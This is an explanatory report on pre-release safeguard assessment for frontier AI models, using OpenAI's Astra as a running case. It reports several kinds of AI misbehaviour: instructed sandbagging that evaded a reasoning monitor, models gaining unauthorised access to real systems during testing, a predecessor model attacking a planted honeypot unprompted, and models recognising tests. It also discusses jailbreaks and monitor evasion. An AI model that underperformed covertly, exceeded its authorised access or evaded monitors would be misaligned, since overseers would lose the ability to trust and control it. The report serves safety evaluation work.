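# Defence-in-depth evaluation of safeguards before deploying a frontier AI model

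## What a safeguards assessment examines before release

In a safeguards assessment, an AI developer uses tests and arguments to judge whether the protections around a model are good enough for release. The assessment applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and to a short list of severe harms: biological and chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks and, increasingly, damage that a model causes without anyone asking for it. A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure that makes it harder for a deployed model to cause severe harm or be used to cause it. Examples include training the model to refuse to help with a nerve agent and asking customers for identification.

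Developers usually assess safeguards after a capability evaluation gives a worrying result. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do at its best, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies call for stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, when a model crosses a threshold, the developer applies safeguards, tests how well they work and asks whether the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the Critical level, the same condition also applies during development, whether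 or not the company plans a release.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in late summer 2026. In August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that it had. In expert-led tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Meanwhile, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the protections. It released the model on 3 September, with a summary in its *Safety overview* (2026) and a longer account in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests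 and safeguards. When a developer finds its own model dangerous but still releases it to the public, the case for release rests on the safeguards.

### Defence in depth

Developers practise defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces this military term to the deep trench systems of the First World War. He finds what seems to be its first nuclear use in 1958, at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, where engineers had worked with "lines of defense" since the Second World War. Nuclear designers wanted layers partly because a plant has to withstand accidents that nobody foresaw, as Drouin (2016) explains in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to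 the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the mature scheme, which has five levels that run from sound design and construction to emergency response outside the plant. Two of the scheme's rules are relevant to AI. The levels should be independent, so that a failure at one does not spread to the next, and having the other levels in place does not justify running a plant while one is missing.

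The familiar picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese and its weaknesses to the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm occurring when they all line up by chance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, use the same diagram for AI safeguards. It fits deliberate misuse less well than hospital accidents, because an attacker looks for the holes and can try again after each refusal. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer got through several of them. A further layer therefore adds less protection if it shares its weaknesses with the existing layers.

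### The layers of a hosted model

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore put safeguards around the model as well as inside it. A harmful request meets them in roughly this order:

1. Access controls determine who can use the model and which of its abilities they can reach, through identity checks, tiers of access and staged release.
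2. The model's own refusal, a product of its training, is the first response to the content of a request.
3. Classifiers, separate models that label inputs, outputs or internal activity as harmful or harmless, can trigger a block before an answer reaches the user.
4. Account review, by automated tools and by people, picks up patterns of misuse that no single conversation would show, and can end in a ban.
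5. Incident response covers what staff do once something has got through: investigate, repair the weakness and, in severe cases, alert the authorities.

The order is a simplification, since some classifiers check the request before the model starts to answer. Some developers also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model can reveal less of it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same scientific knowledge is often useful for developing both vaccines and weapons, and that developers currently rely more on protections applied after training.

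Astra's results show why developers don't rely on a model's refusals alone. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to deal with. OpenAI backed up the refusals with classifiers, and then with offline detection and disruption of threats. It also restricted access by releasing the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers. A wider trusted access programme was to follow, with fewer restrictions for users who pass identity checks and accept accountability.

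The nuclear rule would discourage a developer from leaving out account monitoring just because its classifiers were good. AI developers are more willing to let a strong layer make up for a weak one. The Frontier Model Forum counts flexibility among the advantages of layering, and gives the example of a model that refuses more reliably and so might need fewer restrictions on access. This flexibility has some merit, because every layer burdens legitimate users with delays, checks or mistaken blocks. But it also means an assessor has to do more than check that each layer on a list is present. If a developer has relaxed one layer because another is strong, the assessor needs proof of that strength.

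Some of these layers also guard against a model that acts harmfully on its own, which OpenAI counted alongside malicious users as a route to severe cyber harm from Astra. Checking customers' identities does little to prevent this, because the customer may be honest. OpenAI relied first on training the model to stay within its authorised scope, and second on classifiers to monitor its reasoning and actions and halt activity that looked unauthorised.

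An assessment of a hosted model is valid only as long as the model's weights stay with the developer. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what a model produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere without identity checks, outside classifiers or account review. The stolen copy keeps its trained refusals, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that a small amount of further training can undo them. For Astra, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its internal systems and encrypted checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

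### The steps of an assessment

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, gives the clearest outline of a safeguards assessment in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The institute drew on its own tests of the safeguards on a range of frontier models, some before release and some after. The five steps it proposes cover only misuse safeguards, which the accompanying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, defines as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. The steps do not cover theft of the model.

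The institute asks developers to first state their safeguard requirements. These are based on a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, with what resources, and where AI would help them. In the institute's example, a usage policy forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and the corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. Red-teamers can prove the requirement false because it is a claim about the system, whereas the policy only places a duty on the user, which no test of the system can show has failed. The institute also recommends naming the threat actors and the assumptions, which makes sense because protections that stop a novice may not stop a well-funded team. For malicious users of Astra, OpenAI required that safeguards robustly prevent them from developing exploits for unknown flaws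 in hardened critical systems or carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets.

The developer then draws up a safeguards plan, which describes the protections that the deployed system will have. The institute sorts these into three types by function. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, prevent people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and account bans, keep threat actors from reaching the system. Maintenance safeguards, which include much of incident response, keep the others effective over time. Because some details are commercially sensitive, the institute accepts that a developer need not share all of them with everyone involved.

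Most of the work goes into the third step, documenting evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from fixed tests on existing datasets, such as a set of harmful requests the model should refuse, from automated attacks by other AI systems, and from red-teaming, in which people are authorised to try to defeat safeguards in order to find and measure their weaknesses. Red teams can test one component or all the safeguards together, and the Frontier Model Forum gives reasons for doing both. Testing a single layer shows early on where a fault lies. Testing the whole system is closer to what a real user would encounter, and it can expose weaknesses in how the parts interact even when each works properly alone. The institute considers it important that third parties either gather some of the evidence themselves or examine what the developer has gathered. Their involvement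 matters because developers have an obvious interest in the result.

Estimating risk requires more than test results. If a skilled red team needs several weeks to get past the safeguards, assessors must still estimate how many would-be attackers would persist that long and how much the model would increase their chances of success. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues argue that existing evaluations provide a patchwork of evidence that is hard to connect to real decisions. They describe a hypothetical developer that measures the effort needed to evade its safeguards and uses the result in a model of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm from having access to the AI, compared with other available tools. This gives an estimate of residual risk. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore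 estimates of this kind.

The institute wants developers to have a plan for regular assessment before they make any decision about release. Safeguards that hold on the day of release may not hold later, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. OpenAI reruns the jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that Astra still resists them, and keeps a rapid-response team on call around the clock for new ones. A developer that considers reassessment only after release has based its decision on how the safeguards performed at a single point in time.

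The last step is to decide whether the evidence and the assessment plan are sufficient. The developer combines them into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The institute would like relevant third parties to review this document and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. Sign-off differs between companies. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group there reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

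### How common layered safeguards have become

Most of this was only a proposal a few years ago. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that developers were adopting defence in depth, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. By then, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks describing how they test and control their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) treats defence in depth as the prevailing framework, on the grounds that no single safeguard has proved sufficient.

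The fact that developers have adopted safeguards is little indication of how strong those safeguards are. Bengio and colleagues compared models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and found that, by the developers' own figures, attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, although the rate had been falling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the full expert review that followed in February, adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes pre-release results a less reliable guide to what happens after release.

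Developers have also not agreed on how to compare one set of safeguards with another. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, including access controls and monitoring after release. It also notes that a developer may offer one model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers, and recommends judging each major configuration separately. A single judgement of the model can miss a configuration with weak safeguards.

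## How testing safeguards differs from testing capabilities

A safeguard test measures how much of a model's dangerous ability a user can still reach with the protections running. Evaluators cannot infer this result from a capability evaluation, or vice versa.

| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do at its best? | Can someone get severe harm out of the system despite its protections? |
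| Object tested | The model with safeguards reduced or removed | The product as users meet it, or one of its layers |
| Opponent | A hard task | A person who adapts |
| Usual metric | Share of tasks completed, set against experts or a threshold | Share of harmful requests stopped, or the effort needed to get past |
| What dates the result | Better tools and prompting, further training | New attacks, any change to the safeguards |
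| Effect of too little effort | The model looks less capable than it is | The safeguards look stronger than they are |

Capability testers switch off the classifiers and often use a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse, so that safeguards don't interfere with the test. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish some biology benchmarks, which measure what a model knows or can produce, from refusal tests, which measure whether it responds to a request at all.

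Testers should count repeated attempts differently when testing safeguards, because an attacker learns from each refusal, while a virology question stays equally hard however often the model tries it. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts takes complete control. By contrast, in the company's tests with adaptive attackers, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attacks allowed. If each attack has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that stops 98% of attacks would therefore have about a 64% chance of failing at least once in fifty attempts, and an attacker who learns along the way should do better.

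The results also go out of date in different ways. Once a test shows that a model has an ability, that finding holds as long as the weights don't change, though better prompting or tools may overturn a finding that the model lacks one. A finding that safeguards work can go out of date more easily. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, repeatedly ran its refusal benchmark, BioTIER, on models already in public use. Its paper *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that over three months, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google had added blocking in its API. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again after significant changes to a system, such as a new web-search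 tool, and after outside developments, such as a new way to circumvent safeguards.

### Why both tests need evidence of effort

Weak elicitation (drawing out too little of a model's ability) makes a capability test understate the danger, while weak attacks make a safeguard test overstate the protection. Both errors make release look safer than it is, so testers who report a reassuring result need to describe how hard they tried.

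To test a model's capabilities, the AI Security Institute tries better prompts, different model settings, extra training for the task, and software that lets the model use tools or process its own earlier output. It also breaks any safeguards that hide an ability. The institute still thinks it has a long way to go before it can claim that its results are close to the best a well-motivated actor could get.

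Test results can depend heavily on the set-up, as Astra's cyber tests show. Irregular, a security company, tested the model in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra did break into such targets in expert-led tests, where OpenAI gave it web access, up to 64 subagents and plenty of time. The browser attack took 29 hours, plus 12 more to adapt it to the official release, and the operating-system attack took up to 12 hours. The targets also differed, so the extra resources and time may not explain the whole difference in results. Irregular's results alone would have made a weaker case for rating Astra Critical.

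A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These tests show that Astra can sandbag when instructed, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

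Weak attacks can be harder to spot, because they may look strong. On a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking severe biological harm, Astra's own refusals held 98.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 10.3%. OpenAI had instructed attacker models to write these prompts against past GPT models, which accounts for Sol's poor score and means that Astra faced attacks designed for its predecessors. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data, which makes the result stronger, but the attacker could not revise a fixed prompt after a refusal. Evidence of effort should cover the attackers' skill, time, access and computing budget, and whether they could adapt.

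Capability tests sometimes overestimate a model's ability, too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that some of this came from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The AI Security Institute notes that testers also overestimate ability when they tune their methods on the same tasks they use to score the model, so it uses separate tasks for each. Overestimating ability can lead to unnecessary precautions that burden users, but it is much less dangerous than underestimating it.

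### Refusals and helpful-only models

A model that refuses a capability question is marked wrong, even though it may have been unwilling rather than unable to answer. For example, one of the tests that OpenAI uses for the High threshold in biology has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory know-how, the sort people learn by doing the work or by knowing someone who has. The test's threshold, based on expert consensus, is 80%. Astra scored 63.33%. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, Astra gained 16 questions and its score rose to 90%, above the threshold.

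Counting every refusal as a success gives an upper bound, which is sensible for a cautious decision but makes models hard to compare. Some of Astra's adjusted scores were far above its predecessors', and OpenAI attributes most of the jump to safety training, which had made the model refuse more often. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. This method would give Astra about 86% on the 60 questions above. It assumes that the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, and there is no particular reason to expect that if it refuses the most specialised ones.

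A helpful-only model makes the guess largely unnecessary. OpenAI uses one for its Critical-level biology tests because it has trained the ordinary model to refuse much of that material. Even then, the helpful-only version may not show the model's full capability. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.35 against 0.40 for the ordinary Astra, and OpenAI reported the higher figure. On a test of predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42.

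Helpful-only models are also useful for testing safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that these models let government testers score harmful outputs more precisely. Testers can see what the model would have produced without refusing, and so judge whether a jailbreak recovers the model's full ability or only a degraded version.

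Testing a model without safeguards has its own dangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could evaluate them, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. An assessor who requests maximum elicitation therefore also has to ask how the model will be contained.

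### GPT-6 Astra tested both ways

SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities before release with the production classifiers off, and then tested refusals on a version with safeguards. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests reading any AI safety evaluation by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, two questions borrowed from scientific journal clubs. Both are useful here because the figures are harder to interpret than they look.

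Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. This was the highest score SecureBio had seen, and the 36 virologists who set the human baseline averaged 22.1%. The score supports the claim that Astra knows a great deal about practical virology, but doesn't establish that a novice using it could carry out the work. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory procedures with and without AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no statistically significant benefit overall, though there were signs that they helped with some steps, and many participants in both groups failed to finish. Those models were much older than Astra, so the trial can't show how much Astra would help a novice, but it is a reason not to treat a written test score as a measure of uplift.

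The 57.8% came from an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and excludes refused questions. SecureBio used the helpful-only version for some other tests. In one of these, the model had to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. But on a test of knowledge about human pathogens, the two models scored about the same, with 65.9% for Astra and 66.5% for Sol.

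Astra and Sol differed much more in their refusals. BioTIER contains 398 requests that a model should refuse for general users and 144 that it should answer. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, compared with 66.2% for Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the second, compared with 99% for Sol. The pathogen scores alone would not have revealed this difference, and a high score on them would have been equally compatible with excellent safeguards or none.

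The 82.9% supports the fairly narrow claim that Astra's safeguards stop more requests for designated material than Sol's did when the requester doesn't use a purpose-built jailbreak. About 68 of the benchmark's 398 requests would still get through, and how much this matters depends on which ones they are. Of the 398, 249 concern catastrophic misuse and should be refused unless they come from specially vetted biosecurity evaluators. The other 149 concern dual-use research that verified scientists may legitimately need. The combined percentage would be the same whether all 68 concerned dual-use research or all 68 concerned catastrophic misuse.

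The figure also does not measure the quality of the answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies BioTIER to a different model, explains that a jury of three AI models votes on each response, and that an answer containing only general background or safer alternatives counts as a refusal. Every other response counts as a non-refusal, however much it gives away. *RefusalBench*, which compares models on biological research prompts, found that nine of 18 frontier models hedged but still helped with dual-use requests, which yes-or-no scoring cannot detect. SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that non-refusals vary substantively in risk, and it plans to add finer grading and tests of jailbreak resistance to the benchmark.

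Astra's 95.3% means that it refused about seven of the 144 harmless requests, while Sol refused one or two. The permitted set deliberately includes harmless questions on dangerous-sounding topics, and SecureBio found across 52 models that wrongful refusals were mostly on those questions. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra refuses one in twenty ordinary biology questions.

Together, the two percentages show that Astra distinguishes designated requests from harmless ones better than Sol does, rather than just refusing everything slightly more often. The share of designated requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused is 78 points for Astra and 65 for Sol. This difference is a check on whether a model tells the two groups apart. It is not a basis for approving a release, because it treats answering a designated request as no worse than refusing a harmless one, which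 few people would accept for catastrophic misuse.

### Tests of a model's tendencies

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do or whether its safeguards withstand attack. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) calls these safety evaluations and defines them as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, taking account of how likely and severe the harm would be. The input may be an openly harmful request or an innocent one that carries some risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. In each case, the tester checks whether the model did the right thing.

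Refusal tests like BioTIER fall between capability tests and safeguard tests. They measure a bare model's tendency to decline certain requests, and they also measure the filters when run on the full product. They test how strong the safeguards are only when someone is trying to get past them.

OpenAI used one set-up to test Astra's tendencies, capabilities and safeguards separately. The model worked on difficult hacking exercises in an environment that contained a honeypot, a planted target it was not supposed to touch. The first stage tested tendency. Without being told to attack the honeypot, Astra never tried to exploit it, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 59.6% of cases. OpenAI then instructed Astra to attack the honeypot, and some of the attacks succeeded, so inability did not explain its earlier restraint. Only the last stage tested a safeguard, by checking whether monitors noticed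 the successful attacks. A monitor that saw both the model's actions and its reasoning caught all of them, while one that saw only the reasoning missed many once Astra knew about that monitor.

A particular weakness of tendency tests is that they depend on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, signals inside the model linked its recognition of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

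### The argument from inability

A developer does not need to show that its safeguards work against a particular harm if the model could not give significant help with that harm even without them. Such a model is safe in that respect whatever its users try. This argument from inability does not depend on classifiers or identity checks, and it still holds if the weights are stolen, provided the testers allowed for what a thief could add by further training.

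OpenAI uses stand-in tests to assess whether Astra reaches the Critical level in biology, which concerns helping experts create dangerous new threats or completing the whole engineering process without human help. Testing these abilities directly would be dangerous, so the stand-ins are tasks that should be easier. In the protein test, the model sees about half the laboratory measurements and predicts the rest. This is more constrained than open-ended design, so a poor score suggests that the model can't do the harder task either. Astra's best score was 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. It also missed the thresholds on the other three current tests, and OpenAI concluded that Critical-level safeguards for biology were unnecessary.

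The argument depends on thorough elicitation and a well-chosen threshold. OpenAI calls its four thresholds preliminary, and for three of them it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Sandbagging also threatens the argument, because a model that hides an ability will appear to lack it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts its case on misalignment from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that those capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

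Developers lose the ability to argue that a model is incapable of causing harm well before anyone proves that it is dangerous. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for OpenAI's High level in biology, which concerns helping novices with known threats. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while accepting that laboratory studies might later change the conclusion. It is also considering retiring two of the tests because they may now be too easy, and a test that every new model passes can no longer support a claim of inability. The argument can fail for one threat and still hold for another. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons, but judged it short of the threshold for helping experts with novel ones.

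The capability result determines how much the safeguards have to achieve. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, Anthropic argues that a set of protections meets the standard its policy sets for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. OpenAI expects novices seeking known biological agents to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer. For Astra's cyber abilities, it also has to consider well-resourced groups attacking hardened targets. A refusal rate of 82.9% might be enough for a model whose best advice is already in textbooks, but far too low for one that could help an expert develop a new pathogen.

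## Defining the threats the safeguards must stop

Before anyone can test a model's safeguards, the developer has to specify whom they should stop, what harm they should prevent and which product they protect. Changing any of these can turn a good test result into a poor one.

Even the definition of severe harm can vary widely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Safeguards good enough to prevent harm on the scale described in the first document could still allow the smaller harms covered by the second.

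The product matters because developers don't run every safeguard in every product. OpenAI doesn't run its monitor for unauthorised actions on Astra in the Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In the Responses API, some requests have no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests or pause the conversation automatically. The claim that OpenAI can halt unauthorised activity by Astra is therefore true of some products and only partly true of others.

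### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with an actor. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI considers lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous agents. These differ in skill, money, time and equipment. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), understanding an actor's resources helps a developer see which protections the actor might get around. For example, an identity check that deters a lone novice may barely delay a state, which can issue its own passports.

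The developer then traces the route to harm and looks for the steps where the actor would get stuck without the model. OpenAI suspects that novices mostly get stuck on practical laboratory know-how, so its biology tests for the High threshold cover troubleshooting experiments. Help with a step that the actor could manage with a search engine adds little risk. To distinguish such help from help that adds more risk, OpenAI compares what the model provides with what a person could do using the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, help counts towards the High threshold even if rival models already offer it.

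A threat model should also estimate how many successful exchanges the actor needs. If a safeguard stops 98% of harmful requests, an actor who needs one answer will get it after 50 attempts on average. An actor who needs ten different answers will make about 500 attempts, and each of the roughly 490 failures gives account reviewers a chance to notice. This arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. That assumption fails if the actor finds a universal jailbreak, which works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, because the actor can then use it for all ten answers.

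### Biology and chemistry

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices creating known threats, while its Critical threshold concerns experts creating new ones. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's lower threshold is similar, and *CB Threat Models*, which summarizes it, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of that background. A new threat under OpenAI's Critical threshold would be comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank highest for lethality and ease of spread.

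OpenAI expects the main danger from novices to come from persistent probing for dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. It expects novices to need help with many steps, so it worries less about single safeguard failures and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create friction. OpenAI acknowledges that this need for repeated help is a hypothesis. A novice who is stuck at only one step needs far less help, and a universal jailbreak removes most of the friction.

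An expert who already has the laboratory skills may want only an idea or a design from the model, and one good answer could supply it. Safeguards that work by wearing down a novice would do little to stop such an expert. OpenAI judged Astra to be below the Critical level in biology, so the release did not depend on stopping experts, but the company has begun to prepare for models that could help them. It has identified five bottlenecks to watch: creative ideation, novel design, laboratory assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation.

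OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios for the High level, each with a different pathogen and actor, and used them to describe the stages of making a weapon. It tests its safeguards against that description. It is developing four more scenarios for the Critical level. The company keeps the details private because they could help an attacker.

OpenAI's safeguards cover chemical threats, but the company uses only biology tests to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. All three High-level scenarios involve pathogens. Relying on biology tests does little harm when the result is high enough to trigger safeguards for both. But a model could fall short in biology, and so not trigger the safeguards, even though it would have crossed the same threshold in chemistry.

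### Cyberattacks

For cyber misuse, OpenAI works from three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that can spread by itself between copies of a widely used system, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs to find flaws, build reliable attacks and sustain an intrusion. It considers both small and well-resourced operations.

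OpenAI judges risk across a whole operation or campaign because a user can assemble a harmful workflow from steps that are each permissible. Reviewing unfamiliar code for flaws and checking whether they are exploitable are both ordinary defensive work, but an attacker could spread such steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools so that no single conversation looks alarming. A test that scores one request at a time would miss this. OpenAI also considers attackers who take over a trusted user's account and trusted users who go beyond their approved work.

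The argument that a single safeguard failure does little harm is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. A novice with a biological protocol still has to do the laboratory work, whereas Astra can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. In the expert-led tests, Astra succeeded even though OpenAI's staff were not allowed to offer it any ideas. An attacker who got past the safeguards might therefore need very few successful exchanges. OpenAI gives priority to attacks that people can reuse widely, but it also tracks narrower failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

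Some cyber threats involve no malicious user. OpenAI includes cases where Astra gains substantial unauthorised access, evades security controls or acts against a live outside target without explicit permission from a trusted user. For these cases, OpenAI's safeguards must quickly detect and contain any action that could do significant damage, as a backstop to the model's training.

### From threat model to requirement

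To make a threat model testable, OpenAI first lists the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned deployment and names safeguards against each. It then chooses a measurement and a performance target for every safeguard. Against malicious users, the safeguards can support three claims: that users can't get the dangerous help from the model, that monitors will catch them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access won't misuse it. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, hours of failed red-teaming support the first claim but provide little evidence of how fast staff respond to an alert.

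If the threat is a novice trying to produce a known pathogen, the requirement might be that someone with basic technical training and an ordinary account can't get enough tailored help to produce it before the developer closes the account. A red team could show that the safeguards fail this requirement by getting useful help at every difficult step of a scenario while keeping the account open. A single forbidden answer would not be enough, though it would help the team decide what to try next. It would be enough if the requirement were instead that the model never gives a forbidden answer.

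Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also ties release to threat scenarios. If a model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario Meta has identified, Meta deploys the model once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards.

OpenAI's published cyber requirement for Astra specifies the actors and the outcomes, but not how much resistance would count as robust prevention. OpenAI has a more detailed internal report, but withholds some of the detail because attackers could use it. This is reasonable, but it means outside readers cannot check whether OpenAI set a demanding standard before testing or settled on one that Astra had already met.

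### Prohibited, dual-use and benign requests

A requirement also needs a policy that sorts requests, because a tester can't score a refusal without knowing whether the model should have refused. The usual groups are prohibited, dual-use and benign. IT Brief New Zealand reports that for cyber, Anthropic splits the dual-use group into high-risk and low-risk, and links each group to a different safeguard response.

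The middle group is the hardest because the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-access model, it noted that the same query can be beneficial from a security professional or a biologist and harmful from someone else. For example, OpenAI restricts ordinary Astra users from getting help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, but a vaccine researcher might ask for the same help.

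One response is to add a safety margin by blocking some benign and low-risk dual-use requests as a precaution. Anthropic does this with its classifiers, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for other models. A wider margin makes harmful requests less likely to get through but blocks more legitimate work. In biology, Anthropic later rewrote the rules defining allowed and disallowed content, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer benign requests, and Anthropic checked that it still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content.

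Another response is to vary the rule by user. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts that look risky, which rules out most of the dual-use cyber help the model would normally give. Trusted access loosens the boundary for verified users. Both approaches depend on knowing something about the actor, which is again the hard part of the threat model.

Where evaluators draw the boundary can affect a test score as much as the quality of the safeguards. In OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra avoided over-refusal (refusing a legitimate request) in 97.8% of benign cases, compared with 98.9% for Sol. These tests covered the model's responses without its monitors. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards and reported a refusal figure of 82.9%, so missing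 filters can't explain why its figure is lower. More likely, the two organisations chose different requests, drew the dual-use line in different places and counted different things as safe.

### The form of release

A developer can release one model in several forms, each with its own layers of safeguards. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable, the general-use version, has additional safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

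The threats change most when a developer lets people download the weights. As with stolen weights, only the protections inside the model remain, and users can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can make an existing safeguards report inapplicable, and it expects capability testers to try further training if attackers will be able to do the same.

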